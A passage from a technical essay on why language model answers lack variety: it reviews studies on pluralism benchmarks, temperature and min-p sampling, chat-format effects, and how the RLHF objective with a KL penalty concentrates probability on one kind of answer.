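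One reason may be that a language model wrote the reference perspectives, although people later reviewed them. A model can learn to reproduce another model's description of people's views without getting much closer to the views they actually hold.

Another language model also did the scoring on the adapted benchmark, and how far to trust such scores is unclear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated results, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their automated scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The automated judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it second to last.

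This training also rewards a template. Part of the reward depends on how many lines begin with "In the perspective of", followed by a name and an explanation, and a summary must follow the list. The fixed format makes the answers easier to score, but a model that learns it will set out its answers on free will, lying and gun control in the same way. Training for Overton pluralism can therefore produce template collapse.

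### Positions that never appear

A survey makes up for lost variety only if it covers the full range of positions. If it always omits the same ones, asking again won't reveal them, and readers may not look further because the survey seems complete. A model that defends one position at a time at least makes it obvious that others exist.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available, and measures it as coverage of the set of valid answers. Coverage is the same whether those answers arrive together or one at a time, so the two imaginary models would differ much less in coverage than they do in entropy. The model that gives surveys covers all three positions in a single answer, and the other has about a 79% chance of covering them within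 ten answers.

In ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models Kirsten and colleagues show gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on the relevant Wikipedia list. Each answer contained only one proof or one physicist, so the variety missing across answers was not present within them either. The study did not test philosophical questions.

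Something similar could happen within a survey. A model might name all three positions on free will in every answer but always give the same argument for each, leaving out most of the other arguments. Earlier evidence makes this plausible, since ten values accounted for over 80% of those that models mentioned when judging everyday conflicts.

In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data, the coverage score rises from 0.39 to 0.69 if we count a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models' answers covered it. Different models therefore omit partly different views, and consulting several would help, but about three viewpoints in ten remain uncovered even then. The true uncovered share may be higher, because the ratings come from a handful of people and taking the best of eight favours those that are high by chance.

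Readers may find it hard to notice such gaps. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, asked five students who had taken a philosophy course to pick a question, think it through with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and write a short essay. The students then had up to 20 minutes with a system that presents answers as the outcome of a series of choices, and could revise their essays. For the question "Should we fear death?", the first choice might be whether to start by analysing the concept of fear or from the experience of facing death. The system's maps of philosophical questions contained an average of 140 answers each.

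With ChatGPT, the students could not see the reasoning behind an answer or tell which ideas were missing. One of them said, "I think it deleted a lot of context from its responses." Another, who was writing about death, complained that ChatGPT kept bringing up the same philosophers. After using the new system, all five changed their essays. One reversed their position on whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one separated different readings of the question, and one added open questions at the end.

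This evidence is only suggestive, because the study was very small and the researchers were evaluating their own system. The students also always used ChatGPT first, so another 20 minutes of thinking might have led to some of the same revisions. Their complaints about ChatGPT are more informative than the changes to their essays, because they concern a current product that at least one student described as carefully reporting what different people think.

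A defender of surveys can fairly reply that every answer leaves something out, and that a longer or better-researched survey would leave out less. But someone still has to decide which omissions matter. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the reference set of viewpoints depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible. A panel of American adults and a panel of philosophers would produce different lists for free will, so a survey that covers everything on one list could omit many positions on the other.

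### Equal space as a judgement

An answer that gives three positions a paragraph each suggests that they deserve similar attention. This may be wrong, because the evidence favours one of them or because hardly anyone believes another. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has.

But support can mean the number of adherents or the strength of the reasons, and the two may favour different positions, so any division of space involves a judgement. In the free-will example, a survey that gave compatibilism 60% of the space would treat the share of philosophers who accept it as a guide to its merits. The two versions of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' score reflect the same choice, since one weights every viewpoint equally and the other weights each by how many people hold it.

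The best reply is that arguing for a single position involves a much larger judgement, because it gives the other positions no space. A survey can also explain why one view gets more room, which makes its judgement visible in a way that equal paragraphs without explanation do not.

A model's balanced survey of positions is poor evidence that it would be even-handed when it has to choose. According to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), language models gave balanced answers to questions with no consensus answer, and argued either side when told to debate. But they took definite positions when they had to act as judges. In moral dilemmas, for example, they often favoured saving more lives.

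Conversely, an answer can seem neutral because it is vague. For seven of the models in their study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with people's ratings of political slant from an earlier study. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted. With only seven models, the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance, but it illustrates why neutrality and coverage need separate measures.

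### A list without an argument

Philosophy consists largely of arguments, and a list of positions may not contain any. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, none of whom thought that the models of the time could reliably help with the demanding parts of their work. They found the models too neutral and detached, and individual philosophers called them "bland" and "cowardly". The interviewees valued conversations with colleagues who would take up an idea and push it further. Their opinions concern models of the GPT-4 generation, so they are out of date as a judgment of what models can do.

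The students who used ChatGPT in 2026 made a related complaint. One said it offered many ideas but didn't arrange them so that they "responded to each other". Ye, Huang and colleagues call this "piling up answers". A reader learns that Epicurus thought death was nothing to us and that Thomas Nagel disagreed, but not which assumption divides them or how to decide between them.

This problem concerns how the positions relate, so adding more positions would not solve it. A survey on free will could explain that compatibilists and hard determinists may agree about the causes of our actions but differ over what freedom requires, while libertarians deny that prior causes determine every choice. A reader would then know which questions to settle first. That survey would get the same coverage score as a bare list of the three positions.

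Showing the structure also has drawbacks. One student found the new system overwhelming, and another worried about "losing the plot" and preferred ChatGPT for following a single line of thought. A short list may be the better answer for a beginner with five minutes.

A model could also set out the three positions, explain where they conflict and then argue for one. If it varied the position it defended, every reader would still see all three, and repeated answers would have the same 1.37 bits of variety in stance as those of the model that defends one position at a time. But chance would decide which conclusion each user got. The model could instead let the user choose which position it defends, which would require steerability.

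## What temperature and the chat format can change

A user can ask a model to defend a particular position, but raising the temperature might be an easier way to get varied answers, because it makes the sampling more random. How much it helps depends on how much probability the model already gives to the alternatives.

### The temperature formula

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

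P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

Here z is a token's score, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. The bottom of the fraction is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

odds of token 1 against token 2 = exp[(z₁ − z₂)/T]

The gap between two scores is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The same temperature has very different effects on small and large gaps:

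| Temperature | Gap of 1.25 nats | Gap of 3.75 nats | Gap of 14 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 43 to 1 | 1.2 million to 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
| 17 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

The smallest gap matches the imaginary model that begins its answers on free will with "Philosophers" 70% of the time, "Yes" 20% and "No" 10%. At a temperature of 2, the shares would be 52%, 28% and 20%, so the model would survey the field noticeably less often. With a gap of 14 nats, the second-best token still comes up less than once in a thousand times at that temperature.

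### Describing and sampling

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured gaps of this size. In most of the experiments, the researchers told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which answers to give and how often, then called it 200 times at a temperature of 1. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time, and swapping the percentages made it answer B every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

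On the 70/30 task, the two most likely tokens were 14.75 nats apart. Getting the right mixture would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction to mix the answers, the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for variety widened it. Gaps on the other tasks ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats, and even the smallest would require a temperature of about 7.

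The researchers also compared three base models with their tuned versions. They scored each model by the distance between the requested distribution and the one it produced, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The average distance was about 0.2 for every base model. After post-training, it rose to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 for Mistral-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. But all three base models failed on the two hardest targets, and the tuned Llama beat its base model on one task, the 70/30 mixture.

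This comparison changes both the model and the prompt format, because the base models received three worked examples and the tuned models received the question in the chat format. In a separate test, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen the same base-style prompt, and the distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.46. Most of the difference therefore comes from the model's parameters, and the chat format explains at most a small part of it.

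GPT-4o could describe the distributions that it failed to sample. When the researchers asked for a list of 20 answers in the right proportions, or for the probabilities themselves, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The lists still weren't random, since the answers came in almost the same order each time. Six other changes to the prompt hardly helped. Neither did telling the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. All the numbers it chose fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

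Describing a distribution is easy when the prompt states it, so the survey questions are a better test. For 100 opinion questions, the researchers had GPT-4o estimate in a single call how Americans would answer. The average distance between these estimates and the real survey results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the usual method, which collects one answer from each of 100 simulated people. In a smaller test that asked each simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 0.490 to 0.463 on the 13 questions used to test the effect of temperature.

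The size of the problem varies between models. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number, 73, in only 11% of calls, and when asked to answer A 70% of the time, it did so 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in every call. Among smaller models, the entropies for the occupation question, measured in nats, are equivalent to about 46 equally likely answers for Llama-3.1-8B and about two for Qwen2.5-7B.

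Similarly, a model might know roughly how many philosophers hold each view of free will and still defend the same view every time. But the study covered only short answers. The most likely first tokens of an essay may be closer in probability than the two answers were on the 70/30 task, in which case changing the temperature would have a larger effect.

### Why incoherence comes before new ideas

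Temperature acts on every token in the vocabulary, including those that make no sense in context. Suppose that one answer is 14 nats behind the favourite, and that 100,000 senseless tokens are each 30 nats behind. At a temperature of 1, the senseless tokens almost never appear. At 2, they together receive about 3% of the probability and the alternative answer receives 0.09%, so nonsense is more than 30 times as likely as the alternative. At 17, the favourite is only 2.3 times as likely as the alternative, but the two together come up less than once in 10,000 draws.

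If every step had the 3% chance of nonsense, a 300-token answer would contain about nine stray tokens, and each would become part of the text the model has to continue. The template depends mostly on a few choices, such as whether to open with a hedge or a verdict. A higher temperature makes unusual choices at those points somewhat more likely, but it also adds randomness to the hundreds of other steps where variety has no value.

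Some evidence suggests that post-training particularly narrows the choices early in an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a longer work that includes this research, reports that base models begin with many possible continuations and that post-training concentrates the probability early in the answer. The tuned models received their prompts in the chat format, which may account for some of this effect.

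Experiments with temperature mostly fit this explanation. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that higher temperatures were weakly associated with novelty in stories and moderately with incoherence. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), raising the temperature of OLMo-7B increased novelty at first, but past a point that differed between tasks, quality fell so much that novelty fell too.

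*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted how many of GPT-4o's answers to a prompt differed in ways that mattered for the task. Averaged over eight kinds of task, the count was 1.3 at a temperature of 0, 1.6 at 1 and 1.8 at 2. Most of this small gain came from raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which is already the ordinary setting.

Newer models give similar results. In a story-writing test in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's score for variety of structure was 0.21 with ordinary sampling and 0.20 at a temperature of 1.5, while its quality score fell from 8.21 to 7.91. In the long exchanges between models studied in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the meaning generally moved furthest within an exchange at intermediate temperatures. At a temperature of 2, the text became fragmented, and for some model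 families separate exchanges were unexpectedly similar.

### Min-p sampling

If the trouble with high temperature is the senseless tokens, one remedy is to remove them before drawing, as top-p sampling does. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the best token's:

P(token) ≥ p_base × P(best token)

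The min-p cut-off is strict when the most likely word has a high probability and loose when it does not. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence defines a rainbow and stops just before the word "light". Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4% and makes words such as "water" and "moisture" possible. Min-p then removes everything except "light" and "sunlight".

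Min-p does protect coherence. On school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy at a temperature of 1.5 was 0% with plain sampling and 18.4% with min-p. But accuracy doesn't measure variety, and min-p may add little of it. With p_base at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, min-p removes any token more than 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 nats, behind the most likely one, so an alternative 14 nats behind is never sampled.

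Jiang and colleagues used these settings in the *Artificial Hivemind* test in which 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Fewer pairs were near-duplicates, above 0.9, than with ordinary sampling, but 81% were still above 0.7. They took this as a sign that collapse persists even when the sampling method favours diversity.

Researchers dispute whether min-p favours diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had people rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B, and concluded that min-p was better than top-p for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original analysis had left out the third of them that covered plain sampling. In 12 comparisons with plain and top-p sampling, min-p had a significant advantage in only one after correction for the number of tests. More participants said they preferred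 plain sampling than min-p.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with longer stories and a different rubric, and say it reinforced their findings. In the reanalysis, min-p was ahead only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other available settings. So min-p may reduce the damage from an excessive temperature without doing better than a sensible temperature would. In the first study, min-p's diversity rating was 7.74 out of 10 at a temperature of 1 and 7.96 at 2, compared with 7.66 for plain sampling at 1.

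For this reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* argues that the failure of min-p does not show whether other ways of increasing variety without retraining, such as rewording the prompt, would work. That is right about methods in general, but the result is still useful evidence about temperature. At a temperature of 2, answers remain very similar when min-p filters out the unlikely tokens.

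### With and without the chat format

The chat format can affect variety more than temperature does. *The Price of Format* tested five small chat models on nine tasks, including explaining everyday facts, completing stories and recommending books. Each model received the same instruction either in its usual chat format or as bare text. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and measured variety by the average distance between embeddings, or by the entropy of the topics, places or titles in the answers.

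Variety was higher without the chat format in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Llama-3-8B's variety score on one story task was 0.19 with the format and 0.38 without it. On questions such as how muscles grow, which are closer to a request for an essay, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.21 without the format. When a model was asked 1,024 times for a random news item, nearly all its items in the chat format were about science. Given only the instruction, it also wrote about sport, health and politics.

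The special tokens are only part of the cause. When the researchers replaced them with meaningless tokens, or kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant", answers were still less varied than with the bare instruction. Anything that looks like a conversation seems to trigger the assistant's habits.

This cue affects the answer from the start. With the chat format, the entropy of the next-token probabilities was lower over the first 50 tokens, and raising the temperature increased variety less. The formula predicts this smaller increase if the format widens the gaps between token scores, because a wider gap takes a higher temperature to offset.

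The metaphor about time gives a similar result. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) removed the chat format from 14 models, which then also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The evidence is a two-dimensional map with examples, so it doesn't show how far the river's share fell. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat format also leads models to refer to themselves as language models, and that the researchers could reproduce this behavior by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. Since the phrase "as a language model" often introduces a hedge, part of the template may also depend on the chat format.

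Greater distance between answers can also mean that some of them are bad. *The Price of Format* checked quality by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on a set of instructions and having a reward model pick the best of its answers to each of 805 questions. Answers in the chat format won more often than answers to bare instructions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 39% with the format and 24% without it. For stories, however, *Mind the Gap* found that a request in the chat format lowered both variety and quality compared with giving the model an opening to continue. The format therefore seems to help with tasks that must be carried out correctly and may do harm in fiction, and an essay on free will has something in common with both.

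The loss of quality may come more from the mismatch with training than from the missing format. The same researchers trained another copy of the small Llama on the instructions without any chat format, and tested it without the format too. It gave better answers than the copy trained and tested with the format, and its answers were more varied on most tasks. So a model can learn to follow instructions without the chat format, but users of the main chat apps cannot turn it off.

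### Banning a comma

Temperature and the chat format change how a model arrives at its usual kind of answer. Forbidding a small part of that kind of answer also tests how much the model depends on it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added instructions such as "Do not use any commas in your response" to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. Other instructions banned colons, bullet points or the word "the". The researchers didn't block any tokens during sampling, so the models had to follow the instructions on their own.

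GPT-4o then compared each answer with one written without the ban and rated how thorough both were. The seven tuned models lost between 17% and 48%. The three base models changed much less:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7% | −48% |

The answers were shorter but also contained less information. In a sample of 192 pairs, only about half of the factual claims remained after the ban. Ten human raters, who did not know which answer was which, also found that the ban reduced information more than readability. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the smaller one.

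The models could write better answers under the same restrictions. When the researchers let a model answer freely and then rewrite the result without commas or without "the", Llama kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it followed the ban from the start. Mistral's figures were similar, and Qwen's rose from 13% to 59%. The restricted and unrestricted answers diverged within the first one to three tokens. Banning only conversational openers such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113 and its thoroughness by 40%.

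Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model's competence to a small set of templates. If a ban excludes tokens that these templates require, the model has no other way to answer thoroughly and gives a minimal answer instead. They describe the opener as a trigger for the full answer. This would explain why a trivial ban makes answers so much worse, and why the loss is greatest when the model has to plan and comply at the same time.

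Other explanations are possible. A tuned model may take "no preamble" as a request to be brief, which is often what users mean by it. Base models follow instructions less reliably, and one that ignored the ban would answer as well as before. Their answers also had less room to get worse, since without a ban GPT-4o rated them at about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. The rewriting test is the best evidence against a lack of ability, but it doesn't rule out that the tuned models misread the ban, because the rewriting instructions included an explicit request to stay comprehensive.

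The study also uses "template" for a familiar layout and wording, and it measured thoroughness, not whether different questions got the same sequence of moves. Still, if its interpretation is correct, it is another reason not to rely on temperature. If a model has learned only one way to write a full answer well, random sampling that moves it away from that way won't give it a second, and may just make the answer worse.

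## Why training on preferences favours one kind of answer

Temperature has little effect when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one kind of answer. Preference training can produce such a model even if raters only slightly prefer that kind of answer, because the usual training objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

### The objective and its optimum

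In RLHF, training looks for the model that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to question x. The reward model's score for that answer is r(x, y), and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty for moving away from the reference model has weight β. Some papers use β for the inverse of this weight.

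The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y|x) × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the new model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the new model always gives the same answer, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The penalty is necessary because the model with the highest average reward always gives the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this "distribution collapse" and argues that it is unavoidable when training maximises reward alone.

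To find the best model with the penalty, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the maximum, no such move can help, so extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Its value on answer y is

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers:

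odds after training = odds in the reference model × exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β]

DPO has the same optimum in theory.

### A small gap in reward

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, one of them scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. The odds after training are exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the higher-scoring answer appears 98% of the time.

The penalty does little to prevent collapse here because it is small compared with the gain. If the worse answer scores 0, a model that stays at 50/50 has an average reward of 0.1 and no penalty. A model that always gives the better answer gets a reward of 0.2 minus a penalty of 0.05 × 0.69, which leaves 0.165. The best possible model scores 0.166, so complete collapse is almost optimal.

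The same arithmetic can produce template collapse. Suppose a reference model answers with a balanced survey 20% of the time on free will, 40% on lying and 60% on the good life. If surveys score 0.2 higher than other answers on each subject, training raises these shares to about 93%, 97% and 99%. Readers can then infer very little about the question from the form of the answer. If users ask the three questions equally often, the mutual information between question and form falls from about 0.08 bits to 0.01.

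Training on preferences leads to the same survey template across subjects only if the reward model prefers surveys whatever the subject. If it preferred a survey on free will and a firm verdict on lying, training would make the answers to each question more alike but make the templates for the two questions more different.

### From a small majority to near-total dominance

Reward models usually get their scale from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer one answer depends on the difference in reward:

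share preferring answer 1 = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a majority of 55%. In the first example, then, a preference of 55 to 45 among raters became a ratio of 98 to 2 in the model's answers. The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's favourite when the reference model is evenly split:

| Raters' majority | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
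|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this distortion would occur even if the reward model represented raters perfectly. The trained model matches the raters' shares only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all the answers equally often. Suppose β is 1, but the reference model gives the first of two answers 90% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the second. The trained model's odds of giving the first answer are then 9 × 40/60, or 6 to 1, so it gives the less popular answer 86% of the time.

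Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses it for training without a penalty, where the highest-scoring answer takes all the probability. Xiao and colleagues also apply it to training with a penalty, when the reference model is so lopsided that the raters' preferences hardly matter.

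Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see whether such lopsided cases occur. In most pairs, the reference model assigned one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But every extra token lowers a text's probability, so two answers of different lengths can have extremely different probabilities even if they express the same opinion. The researchers themselves suggest length as a possible cause. Their result is therefore weak evidence that minority opinions disappear.

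They also tried an objective designed to match the reward model's preferences. With Llama-2-7B, it reduced the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. But entropy, their reported measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so closer matching did not clearly make the answers more varied.

The argument is more secure for whole positions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) consider a question on which every answer for one side scores at least Δ more than every answer for the other. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring side by at least exp(Δ/β), however many ways there are to express each view. Real scores probably overlap, since a good essay for the unpopular side may outscore a bad one for the popular side.

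### When raters disagree

A single reward score can't show whether raters mildly agree or are deeply divided. If 55% of raters prefer a balanced answer, the raters may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be split into two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

Reward models may also give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 human ratings and 12,500 human comparisons for *Artificial Hivemind*. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 compared each of 10 pairs. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better.

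The researchers compared the average human judgements with scores from six leading reward models and four model judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three kinds of score followed human judgements less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. If a reward model scores two answers 0.1 apart when people like them equally, and β is 0.05, training will favour the higher-scoring one by more than 7 to 1.

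Part of the drop in correlation is probably a statistical effect. Correlations tend to be weaker when the items differ less, and the researchers selected answers of similar quality. Answers with widely scattered ratings also tend to average near the middle of the scale. The sets with the most disagreement were small too, with 15 to 120 of the 750 rated answers (2% to 16%). The finding makes it plausible that reward models rank answers to open questions in ways that don't reflect human preferences, but it doesn't show that these rankings favour balanced surveys.

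### Typicality bias

Errors in the reward matter more if they all point the same way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they do, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and model the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α × ln π_ref(y|x)

plus a noise term that is the same for all answers to a question. The number α is the strength of the bias. When we put this reward into the formula for the optimum, the reference probabilities appear twice and combine into a power:

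π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is three times β, the power is 4, and the shares become about 87%, 11% and 2%. The most familiar answer now dominates, although it is no better than the others. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.25, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to each token and is trained into the model.

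Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether people rated the more probable answer as more helpful.

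The more typical answer usually got the higher rating, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. As the difference in typicality rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, an answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers included pairs with different correctness ratings and adjusted for correctness, the estimates for α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

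They also checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 54% to 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. These figures are not adjusted for correctness, because most of the datasets had no separate correctness ratings. In one dataset, GPT-4 had made the judgements.

The evidence for a bias is fairly good, but we can't use these values of α directly in the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 300 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57/300, or 0.0019, on the whole answer. With β at 0.05, using 0.57 directly would give a power of 12.4, while the converted value gives about 1.04, which would hardly change the shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

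The bias could still matter at a lower β, or between answers that differ greatly in probability. Text to which a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for quality that the correctness ratings did not capture.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model is the one used to measure typicality. In practice the reference is usually the model after SFT, while the researchers measured typicality with base models. If the two differ, their probabilities don't combine into a single power. Typicality bias then favours whatever is typical under the base model, which on free will might be a forum argument. Typicality bias can explain balanced surveys only if one of the two models already produced them often.

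The researchers also propose a remedy, which is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities.

### A target that has already collapsed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that better optimisation or more computing power would reduce variety. They show that following the gradient of the usual objective moves the model towards the optimum π*. If π* contains only one kind of answer, a better optimiser will reach it more reliably.

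They describe two common ways for this to happen. In the first, the penalty is weak and rewards differ slightly. With β at 0.001, which they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that started out equally likely.

In the second case, several good answers get exactly the same reward, as when a program checks whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The reward term then cancels, so the relative odds of the good answers stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution was a thousand times as common as another before training, it is still a thousand times as common at the optimum.

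This second case doesn't support the paper's title very well. Training leaves the ratio between the good answers unchanged, so any lack of variety among them was there before training. The case does show that lowering β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, cannot make a rare good answer as likely as a common one.

When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, the strength of the penalty, β, determines which is more likely at the optimum. In one of the paper's examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as common in the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum if β is about 0.13. Above that value the common answer is more likely, and below it the higher-scoring answer is. At a β of 0.01, the higher-scoring answer is about ten billion times as likely as the other. A strong penalty keeps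 both answers in use, but it also keeps more bad answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to design a correction. They raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model seldom gives, exactly enough to make all the good answers equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality. This result is some evidence that the objective limits variety in real training as well as in theory.

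### What the penalty guarantees

An objection to this argument is that the KL penalty never removes an answer completely. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, because exp(r/β) is always positive. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove this in an appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, in which one model is trained to produce subtle mathematical errors that another must detect. They needed to rule out the first model repeating a single error forever, and they conclude that it "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

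The proof is correct, but it only guarantees a probability above zero. At odds of 55 to 1, a sample of 50 answers has about a 60% chance of containing the rarer answer. If the reward gap doubles to 0.4, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 and the chance falls below 2%. At 10⁴³ to 1, if a billion users each asked a billion times, almost certainly none of them would see it. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weight approaches zero.

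Sampling settings can prevent a less likely answer from ever appearing. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90%, and discards the rest. If two answers diverge at a single token and one answer's token has a 98% probability, the sampler discards the other token before choosing.

So the mathematics in the two papers is consistent, but "collapse" means something different in each. For someone who reads one answer, or even fifty, the size of the probability matters much more than whether it is zero.

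### Does maximising expected return cause collapse by itself?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame a more basic part of the objective, the average reward itself, which reinforcement learning calls the expected return. They study how probabilities change during training and leave out the penalty. Their learner has a separate adjustable score for each answer, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. For any two answers i and j,

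rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's probability, so an answer that is already common gets a larger boost.

Suppose two good answers each get a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, while a bad answer gets 0 and has a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one gets a boost of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the other gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so its lead grows even though the two are equally good. If we apply the formula until the bad answer falls to 0.1%, the more common good answer goes from 1.7 times as likely as the other to about 9 times as likely.

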